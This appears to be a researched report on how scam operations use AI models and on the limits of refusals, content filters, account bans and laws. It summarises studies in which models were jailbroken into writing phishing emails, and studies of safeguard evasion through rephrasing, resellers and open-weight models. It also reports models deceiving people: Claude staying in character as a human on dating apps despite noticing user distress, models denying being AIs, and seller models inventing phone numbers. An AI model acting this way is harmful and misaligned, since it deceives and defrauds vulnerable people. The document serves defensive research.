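The Telegram bot gave its users access to several AI models. Its makers marketed it for romance scams and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" (EQ refers to emotional intelligence). The bot could also generate profile images and supported several languages for targets in places such as the United States, Japan and Korea. The service and its linked channels were mostly in Chinese.

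Anthropic reports more than 10,000 monthly users, which suggests strong demand for this kind of help. But it doesn't report how many of them were running scams, how many chose Claude over the other models, or how much anyone stole.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its scams section has only one case, a network of more than 20 dating apps. An app studio in China used Claude to build the apps and to play many of the people on them, but advertised the service as fully human. Users in the United States paid for messages and matches with coins they bought in the app. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people.

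The studio mixed real people into the same feed, about one for every three AI personas. It paid these gig workers for each message, video call and social media follow. They did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing on live video, which helped convince users that everyone on the app was real. When they messaged users, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

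This case is very different from romance baiting. It involved no fake investment, and Anthropic doesn't connect the studio to any scam compound. But it is relevant evidence about automation, because a business had a model run thousands of friendly or romantic conversations with paying customers. Insiders had described only limited pilots, and the seven-day trial relied on volunteers.

The personas exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or about 170,000 a day. Matching that would take nearly 340 operators working every day, each handling 500 messages a shift. The apps therefore saved a lot of labor if they would otherwise have employed people. Most of the conversations may have been short, since the average is at most 94 messages per person. Small payments also suit automation, because a bot's mistake on a dating app loses the studio only the price of a few coins, whereas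 a mistake in the Sinker can waste weeks of a syndicate's work.

Anthropic gives no figures for revenue or losses from the apps. Its report defines uplift as how much more harm someone caused with AI than without it, but does not make that comparison for the apps.

The case also shows how little a company can learn from reading one conversation. The studio's system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion or roleplay app, and no exchange showed the payments or the deception. In effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude answered in character. In a few, including some where users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still stayed in character.

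The studio reached Claude through resellers and proxies in China, a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic often bans such accounts through its general checks for account abuse. A company can therefore ban a scammer for hiding their location without learning of the scam, and any count of scam accounts would leave out that ban.

Anthropic chose its cases because they were the most notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical. A single scam case in eight months therefore doesn't mean that scams are rare on Claude or that scammers have mostly moved to full automation.

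### Three scam checks for every scam

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. Typically, a user sends a screenshot of a suspicious text and asks whether it is a scam.

It isn't clear what OpenAI counted. In his forum talk, OpenAI's Stubbs first compared interactions, with up to three scam checks for each interaction with a scammer, then rephrased this as three people protecting themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse ChatGPT. *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a company newsletter from the week before, also compares people with attempts. *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025) compares interactions with attempts and leaves out "up to". These are different ratios, because a worried person may send five messages about one text and an operator may send hundreds of requests in a day.

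According to the newsletter, scam checks account for about 15 million messages a month. If the ratio compares messages, scammers sent about 5 million at three to one, though the number could be higher because OpenAI's wording is "up to" three. Even if compound workers sent all 5 million, each of the estimated 300,000 workers would average only about 17 a month. At one to one, the average would be 50 a month, or fewer than two a day.

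That is hard to reconcile with the insiders' accounts of daily use, because an operator who translates whole conversations would need far more than two messages a day. Perhaps OpenAI recognizes only a small part of scammers' use, or daily use is much less common across the industry than among the people interviewed. The count may also miss operators who reach a model through wrapper software.

The measured ratio of scam checks to scammers' messages rises when OpenAI misses some of the scammers' messages. If it counts the scam checks correctly, a measured ratio of three to one is really 1.5 to one when it recognizes half of the scammers' messages, and one to one when it recognizes a third of them.

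Scam checks may well prevent a lot of fraud, but the ratio would not measure harm even if the counts were perfect. Many checks presumably concern honest emails, or crude scams that the person would have ignored anyway, while a scammer can send one AI-written text to thousands of phones. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT helped people correctly identify every scam operation the company disrupted in the months before the October report, but it doesn't publish how often the answers were wrong or how many people kept their money because of them. At the time, OpenAI was also promoting ChatGPT as a safety tool through a new program with AARP.

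### The missing numbers

OpenAI reported on more than 40 banned networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that total includes hackers and political influence campaigns. The scam cases usually refer to a "cluster" or "network" of accounts without giving its size. They also don't include the share of all accounts or messages that involve scams, the share of scammers the company catches, how long scammers are active before a ban, or how many come back. On returns, OpenAI says only that large scam centers very often try to restart, and Anthropic describes one banned operator, who ran a platform for virus researchers and regained access within days.

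AI companies have good reason to keep some details private, since scammers could use them to avoid detection. But totals for a whole service would reveal little about how its checks work, and social media companies already publish some. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that the company removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts associated with scam centers in 2025, along with more than 159 million scam ads. That is about 36 accounts for each of the estimated 300,000 compound workers, which fits survivors' reports that they had to change accounts often.

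Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026) mentions that scammers use AI to create personas and write scripts in many languages. But the 150,000 accounts were counted because they were linked to scam centers, whether or not they used AI, and Meta's figures don't show how many did.

Published rates can also be misleading. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company took down 92% of those scam ads before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the ads Meta removed, so it doesn't show how many it missed. For some other kinds of content, Meta estimates prevalence by labeling samples. Its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organizes their work. An AI company's first figures for scams would probably be at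 least as unstable.

To estimate how common scammers are, an outside researcher would need a random sample of accounts, including ones that no classifier had flagged. In an invented example, a service has 100 million accounts and its classifier flags 20,000 of them, of which reviewers confirm 16,000 as scammers. The reviewers then check 100,000 of the other accounts at random and find 10 more scammers. That implies about 10,000 undetected scammers on the whole service, so the classifier has caught about 62% of all scammers. Because the estimate depends on only 10 accounts, the true share could easily be from 47% to 77%. Reviewers would also miss some scammers whose chats look ordinary.

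Researchers could use seized devices, such as the phones from Shunda, to check a company's detection rate without relying on its reviewers. If investigators found 400 ChatGPT accounts on the devices and OpenAI had banned 60 of them before the militia captured the site, its detection rate for that compound would be 15%. The time between each banned account's first scam message and its ban would show how long detection took. To count how often banned users returned, researchers would need to know which later accounts the company had linked to the same people.

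None of this would measure uplift, but the companies may hold some data that could. When operators use a company's model to translate both sides of a chat, the record shows how long each target keeps replying. The release dates of new models are unrelated to any one scam, so if targets kept replying longer right after operators switched to a better model, that would be evidence that model quality matters. However, this would compare the new model with the previous one, not with a playbook and Google Translate.

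Measuring stolen money would require records from several companies. "False Witness" describes scammers who used ChatGPT to draft messages, some of which told victims how to send cryptocurrency. If such messages contain a wallet address, a blockchain analyst could add up what the wallet received, and a messaging company could count how many people the scammers contacted. Companies already share some information about scams. Meta (2026) reports that it removed more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and other assets that posed as Japanese women looking for relationships, in a case that involved its fraud information exchange, FIRE. Researchers would need similar access, with strict privacy rules to protect people who wrote private messages to someone they believed was a friend or partner.

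## What refusals, filters and account bans can reach

Much of what scammers ask a model to do would be harmless if anyone else asked for it. The table covers six tasks that scam operations have given to models.

| Task | Does the request look harmful? | Safeguard that could notice | What the scammer could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a chat | No | Account monitoring, if one account translates the same lines for many people | Translation programs, bilingual workers |
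| Writing a friendly reply | No | Account monitoring, or a filter that reads the whole conversation | The playbook, the operator's own words |
| Inventing a life story | Rarely, since novelists and game players ask for the same thing | Account monitoring, if one persona turns up in many accounts | An old persona |
| Forging a document | Usually, if it names a real agency or person | Refusal, content filter | Image-editing software, a paid forger |
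| Scripting a demand for money | Often, if it contains a threat or a false debt; less so if it reads as investment advice | Refusal, content filter | The playbook, senior staff |
| Running an automated chatbot | Sometimes, but the system prompt can look like a companion app's | Account monitoring, identity checks on API customers | Another company's model, an open-weight model, more operators |

Refusals and content filters are most likely to stop forged documents and demands for money, which take up little of a compound's labor. They don't catch all of these, and the network around Poipet used OpenAI's models to make images of forged passports. For the translations and friendly messages that take up most of operators' time, account monitoring is often the only safeguard. A syndicate that lost access to every model would be hurt most by losing its automated chatbot, because it would have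 to hire people to replace it. Perhaps few operations depend on one yet, since OpenAI called it unusual that the fake dating agency in "Date Bait" combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot.

### How readily models refuse

In 2025 Reuters reporters asked six popular chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older Americans (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but all six complied after mild persuasion or a claim of a legitimate purpose. They were also inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later when the reporter repeated the request in a new session.

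Inconsistent refusals offer weak protection because a scammer can ask again. If a chatbot refuses a request 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a scammer who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. However, account monitoring could detect the repeated failed attempts.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), working with Reuters, ran a more systematic test. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* reports that they sent each of six models 40 requests, 10 for each of four ways of asking. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 helped least. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one way of asking.

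The researchers then sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on a link. Employees of the security company Proofpoint's clients fell for 5.8% of simulated phishing emails, according to Carrier Management. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the 11% is per person and most volunteers received more than one email. Counted per email, the volunteers' rate was 12 out of 268, or 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's. Retired volunteers and office workers may also react differently. The study shows that chatbots will write phishing emails that work on some people, but it included no emails written by people for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much chatbots help scammers.

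The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how much language models help with whole frauds instead of single emails (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*). The researchers asked 14 models sequences of 12 questions about romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, from planning the crime to expanding it. Another model graded the 20,088 answers from 1 (a refusal) to 6, with 2 for generic information and 4 for material ready to use.

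On that scale, 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. Two open-weight models with their safeguards removed scored 4 or more on 22.5% of their answers. One of these wrote backstories for fake dating profiles while advising the user not to create a fake persona. Harmless-sounding requests raised the average score by 0.86 points compared with openly criminal ones.

Mai and colleagues conclude that the information models provide adds relatively little to fraud unless someone makes a serious effort to get around the safeguards. They had experts judge what a web search would have provided instead of running the searches. The conclusion is also of limited use for judging compounds, which already have playbooks and mostly want help with live conversations. The test didn't measure that help because it used fixed questions and no victim.

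A more recent test did include the conversation. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten current models play a seller who offers free furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. In the real version of this scam the furniture never arrives. The same model also played the buyer, in one of four personas from trusting to guarded. Each model had 120 conversations, with these results:

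| Seller model | Weights | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller accepted payment on delivery | Buyer left or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 | Open | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
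| Nemotron 3.5 | Open | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |

A refusal rate alone would be misleading. Claude Opus refused or warned the buyer only seven times, but in 88 other conversations it agreed that the buyer would pay on delivery, so the buyer lost nothing. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other person's money.

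The payment rates are a poor guide to how real people would behave. A model played each buyer and had information that it was in a simulation, and a seller may have done well only because the same model played a gullible buyer. The seller's instructions also left out that the furniture didn't exist, so some models may have treated the sale as honest. That wouldn't excuse the 33 phone numbers that sellers invented, some to reassure the buyer who wanted proof of identity. In 133 conversations, the seller identified a possible scam and the buyer still paid.

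A model's refusal rate in one test is a poor guide to how the company's next model will behave, or to how the same model will respond to a different request. In 2025 Grok was among the models that readily wrote phishing emails, while Claude and GPT were the most resistant. In Squire's test a newer Grok refused every time, and a newer Claude and GPT played the seller in all their conversations. If eight of the ten models will nearly always carry on a conversation that involves openly asking for money, refusals are unlikely to stop small talk about someone's day.

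A model could also refuse to pose as a human. Gressel and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the instructions they had written for their seven-day trial. They asked each model five questions, such as whether it was a bot, and repeated each question in 20 separate sessions. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. Gressel and colleagues found that a plain instruction was enough to override the models' training to disclose this.

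These are old models, but Claude also stayed in character on the dating apps that Anthropic found in 2026. Whether a model discloses that it is an AI matters only when it is talking to the target directly. If an operator copies the model's replies into a chat, a target who asks whether they are talking to an AI is asking the operator, who can just say no. The operator would also never pass on a safety warning like those Muse gave its buyers.

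### What content filters notice

Gressel and colleagues also tested three content filters that companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They couldn't ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each type. The romance-baiting dialogues covered seven days of the Hook and Line stages. A dialogue counted as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

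| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers judged every flag on the romance-baiting dialogues to be false. For example, OpenAI's filter classified an affectionate, teasing message as harassment. The dialogues ran to 30 to 50 turns a day. Over 280 turns, a filter that wrongly flags only one message in about 1,350 will flag 18.8% of conversations, so a genuine couple who wrote as much might trigger it just as often.

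OpenAI's and Google's filters caught none of the tax scams because these filters were designed to detect abuse and toxic language, not fraud. Llama Guard 3, which has categories that cover crimes, caught nearly all the tax scams, which were full of threats and urgent demands.

Filters can't catch most single messages in the Hook and Line stages of romance baiting, because friendly text contains nothing to flag. A later test by some of the same researchers suggests that filters do better once money comes up. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer Llama Guard 4 on a different set of AI-written romance scams. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the filter caught about nine in ten of the scams and wrongly flagged 3% of similar but harmless conversations.

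This apparent progress may partly reflect a difference between the two sets of dialogues. The earlier ones stopped before the Sinker. The later ones were meant to show emotional trust leading to exploitation, and the researchers' own rule for detecting them requires an instruction to the target or a mention of payment. Llama Guard 4 may have flagged them more for the request for money than for the affection before it. In scam compounds, senior staff usually make that request, perhaps without a model.

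GAVEL, a different kind of detector, examines a model's internal activity as it writes. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained it to recognize 23 elements, such as building trust, engaging emotionally and discussing payment tools, and combined these into rules. Emotional engagement alone doesn't trigger the romance-scam rule, so a supportive conversation should pass. GAVEL caught nearly all the romance scams in their tests, but across all its rules it also flagged 8.8% of one set of ordinary conversations and 0.8% of another. Only whoever runs the model can use such a detector, so a scammer running an open-weight model could leave it out.

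### Reading the whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues propose that models judge how a conversation develops instead of judging each message separately. A stranger who becomes intimate very quickly and then brings up investments is more suspicious than one who does only one of these things.

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) tested scam detectors on 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters. Half the conversations had more than 469 messages. A detector that checked one message at a time caught about 7% of the scams, and one that read only the last six messages caught 48%. A model that read the whole transcript caught 97.6%.

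Their own system caught all 83. After the third message, one model summarizes the conversation and estimates the threat. It updates the summary every two to five messages, more often if the threat seems high. Another model decides whether the conversation is heading toward a scam. In half the cases, the system gave its first warning by the sixth message.

The collection contained only scams, so a detector that flagged everything would also have caught all 83. The fraudsters had posed as military officers, oil workers and celebrities, which are familiar disguises that a model might recognize almost immediately. A scammer in a compound who poses as a modest beauty entrepreneur may be harder to spot.

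False alarm rates have to be measured in other tests. The system wrongly flagged 2.7% of 150 ordinary conversations, and the model that read whole transcripts flagged 1.3%. The system also flagged five (6.6%) of 76 harmless conversations that the researchers wrote to resemble the start of a scam. Ten of the 76 began with a genuine wrong number, and the system flagged two of those. The compounds often open their scams by pretending to have reached a wrong number.

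An AI company can detect a scam from a conversation only if it sees enough of the conversation. When its model runs an automated chatbot, the software usually resends the recent history with every request, so the company has most of what it needs. An operator who asks for one translation at a time reveals much less. The target's phone holds the complete conversation, so a detector there would work whichever model the scammer used, even if they used none. But the target would have to install the detector and trust it more than the new friend who is scamming them.

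### Honest users who ask for the same things

Refusing every request for text that could be used in a scam would greatly hinder honest users, such as translators working on love letters and threats, novelists inventing swindlers, and teachers of fraud prevention who need examples. Scammers would lose little, since they could use a playbook or try another model instead. Dave Willner, who once led OpenAI's trust and safety team, told Reuters that built-in defenses against fraud often block legitimate requests and allow illegitimate ones. He said companies have to balance the two kinds of error to stay competitive.

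People targeted by scams have the most to lose from filters that block scam messages, because they paste suspicious messages into the model and ask whether to believe them. A scammer might ask the model to improve the very same text. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. At that ratio, a filter that identified scam messages perfectly and blocked them all would block up to three requests for help for every request from a scammer.

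Account monitoring can avoid this by looking at behavior over time, but scammers are so rare that even an accurate detector mostly flags honest people. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to scammers. A detector catches 95% of the scammers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else:

scammers flagged = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

honest users flagged = 9,999,000 × 0.005 = 49,995

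The detector flags 50,945 accounts, and only 1.9% of them belong to scammers. If the company banned them all automatically, it would ban about 53 honest users for every scammer. Reviewers could check the accounts first, but at ten minutes each that would take about 8,500 hours, or roughly five people working for a year. A large company could afford that, but the reviewers would read the private conversations of nearly 50,000 innocent people.

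The 0.5% is also optimistic. The system built by Adnan and colleagues flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations. If it flagged the same share of honest accounts, it would flag about 270,000 of them, and fewer than one in 250 flagged accounts would belong to a scammer. It would have more chances to wrongly flag accounts with many conversations.

A second clue improves the result much more than a slightly better detector would. Scammers in one operation often share payment details, devices or connections, so reviewers could start with flagged accounts that are linked to other flagged accounts. Suppose 60% of the flagged scammers have such links, but only 1% of the flagged honest users do. The company would then review 570 scammers and about 500 honest users, so more than half of the accounts it reviews would belong to scammers. It would miss the 380 flagged scammers with no visible links, and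 honest people who share an office or university network may also look linked.

A tip from another company helps by narrowing the search. Suppose a messaging service passes on the text of a known scam, and the AI company finds 2,000 accounts that have handled similar text, 200 of them run by scammers. The same detector, used only on these accounts, flags 190 scammers and nine honest users, so 95% of its flags are correct. The numbers in these examples are invented. The Poipet case began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI says it later passed further signals to industry partners and the authorities.

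### What bans and identity checks cost a scammer

A ban deprives a scammer of an account, but a new one may be free. Suppose replacing an account takes an operator one hour of a 15-hour shift. A monthly ban would then take up about 0.2% of the operator's working time, and a daily ban almost 7%. How quickly a company detects scammers may therefore matter more than how many accounts it bans.

A ban can disrupt many more scammers when the account belongs to a business that serves them. Closing the API account behind a program like KT Smart Translation could interrupt hundreds of operators at once, but only until the vendor connects another model, which is quick if the software already connects to 20 providers. Pressing app stores, web hosts and payment companies to drop the vendor would be harder to get around, because it would affect the whole program. But these programs also have honest customers,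 and their vendors can reopen under other names.

Identity checks for API customers would make it harder for a banned vendor to return and would help investigators link accounts. Checking personal documents alone would be weak, because syndicates already buy identities in bulk for social media. Checks on companies look more promising. An AI company could have found out that KT's supposed operator wasn't in Singapore's company register with one search.

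Resellers are convenient for honest developers, but they complicate identity checks because the company that made a model may not know who is using it. Squire reached all ten models through OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes customers' requests to many providers. The studio behind the dating apps also reached Claude through resellers. Identity checks would have to cover resellers too, and they couldn't cover an open-weight model running on a scammer's own computer.

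### Where scammers go after a ban

A refusal or ban sets a scam operation back only by the difference between the model it loses and the next-best one it can use. Squire's results suggest that this difference can be small. Buyers paid in advance in 76% of conversations with the six open-weight models and 40% of those with the four closed models (54% without Grok). Fees for both sides of the conversation came to less than half a cent per payment with four of the open-weight models and about 13 cents with Claude Opus.

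Scam compounds may not switch models so freely. Insiders described strict orders to avoid Chinese models, which would once have ruled out many of the best open-weight ones. That obstacle now looks smaller, because Nemotron comes from the American company Nvidia and Muse from Meta. Nemotron never refused in Squire's test, but the test was in English, and a replacement model could be much worse at Kyrgyz or Malayalam. A compound would also need someone to run an open-weight model, or a host willing to run it for them.

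Some direct evidence shows what people do when a safeguard stops them, but little of it concerns scams. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 report that the people it banned increasingly seemed to use several AI models. One influence operation, probably from Russia, returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts that appeared to be meant for other models. Others stayed with the same model and changed their requests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking users who asked for help with malware one step at a time after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests.

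The researchers who built Chatterbox ran into refusals from some models and found substitutes within the same project. A syndicate with its own AI specialists could presumably do the same, while a gang of ten might give up or go back to Google Translate.

None of these cases shows what a banned scam operation used next or whether its work suffered. Researchers could learn this from seized phones by comparing how many targets each operator handled in the weeks before and after a ban. If that number fell and stayed down, the ban would have had an effect even though other models were available.

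### Laws that apply whichever model scammers use

Heiding and Lermen want governments to require AI companies to look for misuse, and to consider making them pay for losses that result from inadequate safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. A rule that applied to all of them would at least remove that reason for weak safeguards. But liability could also lead companies to refuse honest requests more often, and courts would struggle to decide how much of a loss to blame on a translated message. Texas has made it a crime to run financial scams with AI-generated media or phishing messages, but doesn't hold AI providers liable, according to Carrier Management.

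Other laws put duties on the businesses that carry scammers' messages and money, and these duties apply whichever model a scammer uses. Since October 2024, UK payment companies have had to reimburse most victims of bank transfer fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving companies splitting the cost. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on payment rules that can make an online platform repay banks for fraud losses if the platform was told about fraudulent content and left it up. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in 2025, applies first to banks, telecom companies and some online platforms. It requires them to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of up to about A$50 million. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework makes banks and telecom companies cover some phishing losses if they neglected specific duties.

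These laws give companies a financial reason to stop suspicious payments and close scam accounts, and they could reduce losses even if every operator had an excellent model. But they only partly cover romance baiting. The UK's reimbursement rule covers transfers within the country, so it doesn't apply when a victim sends cryptocurrency from their own wallet. Singapore's framework excludes payments that the victim authorized, and victims of romance baiting normally authorize theirs.
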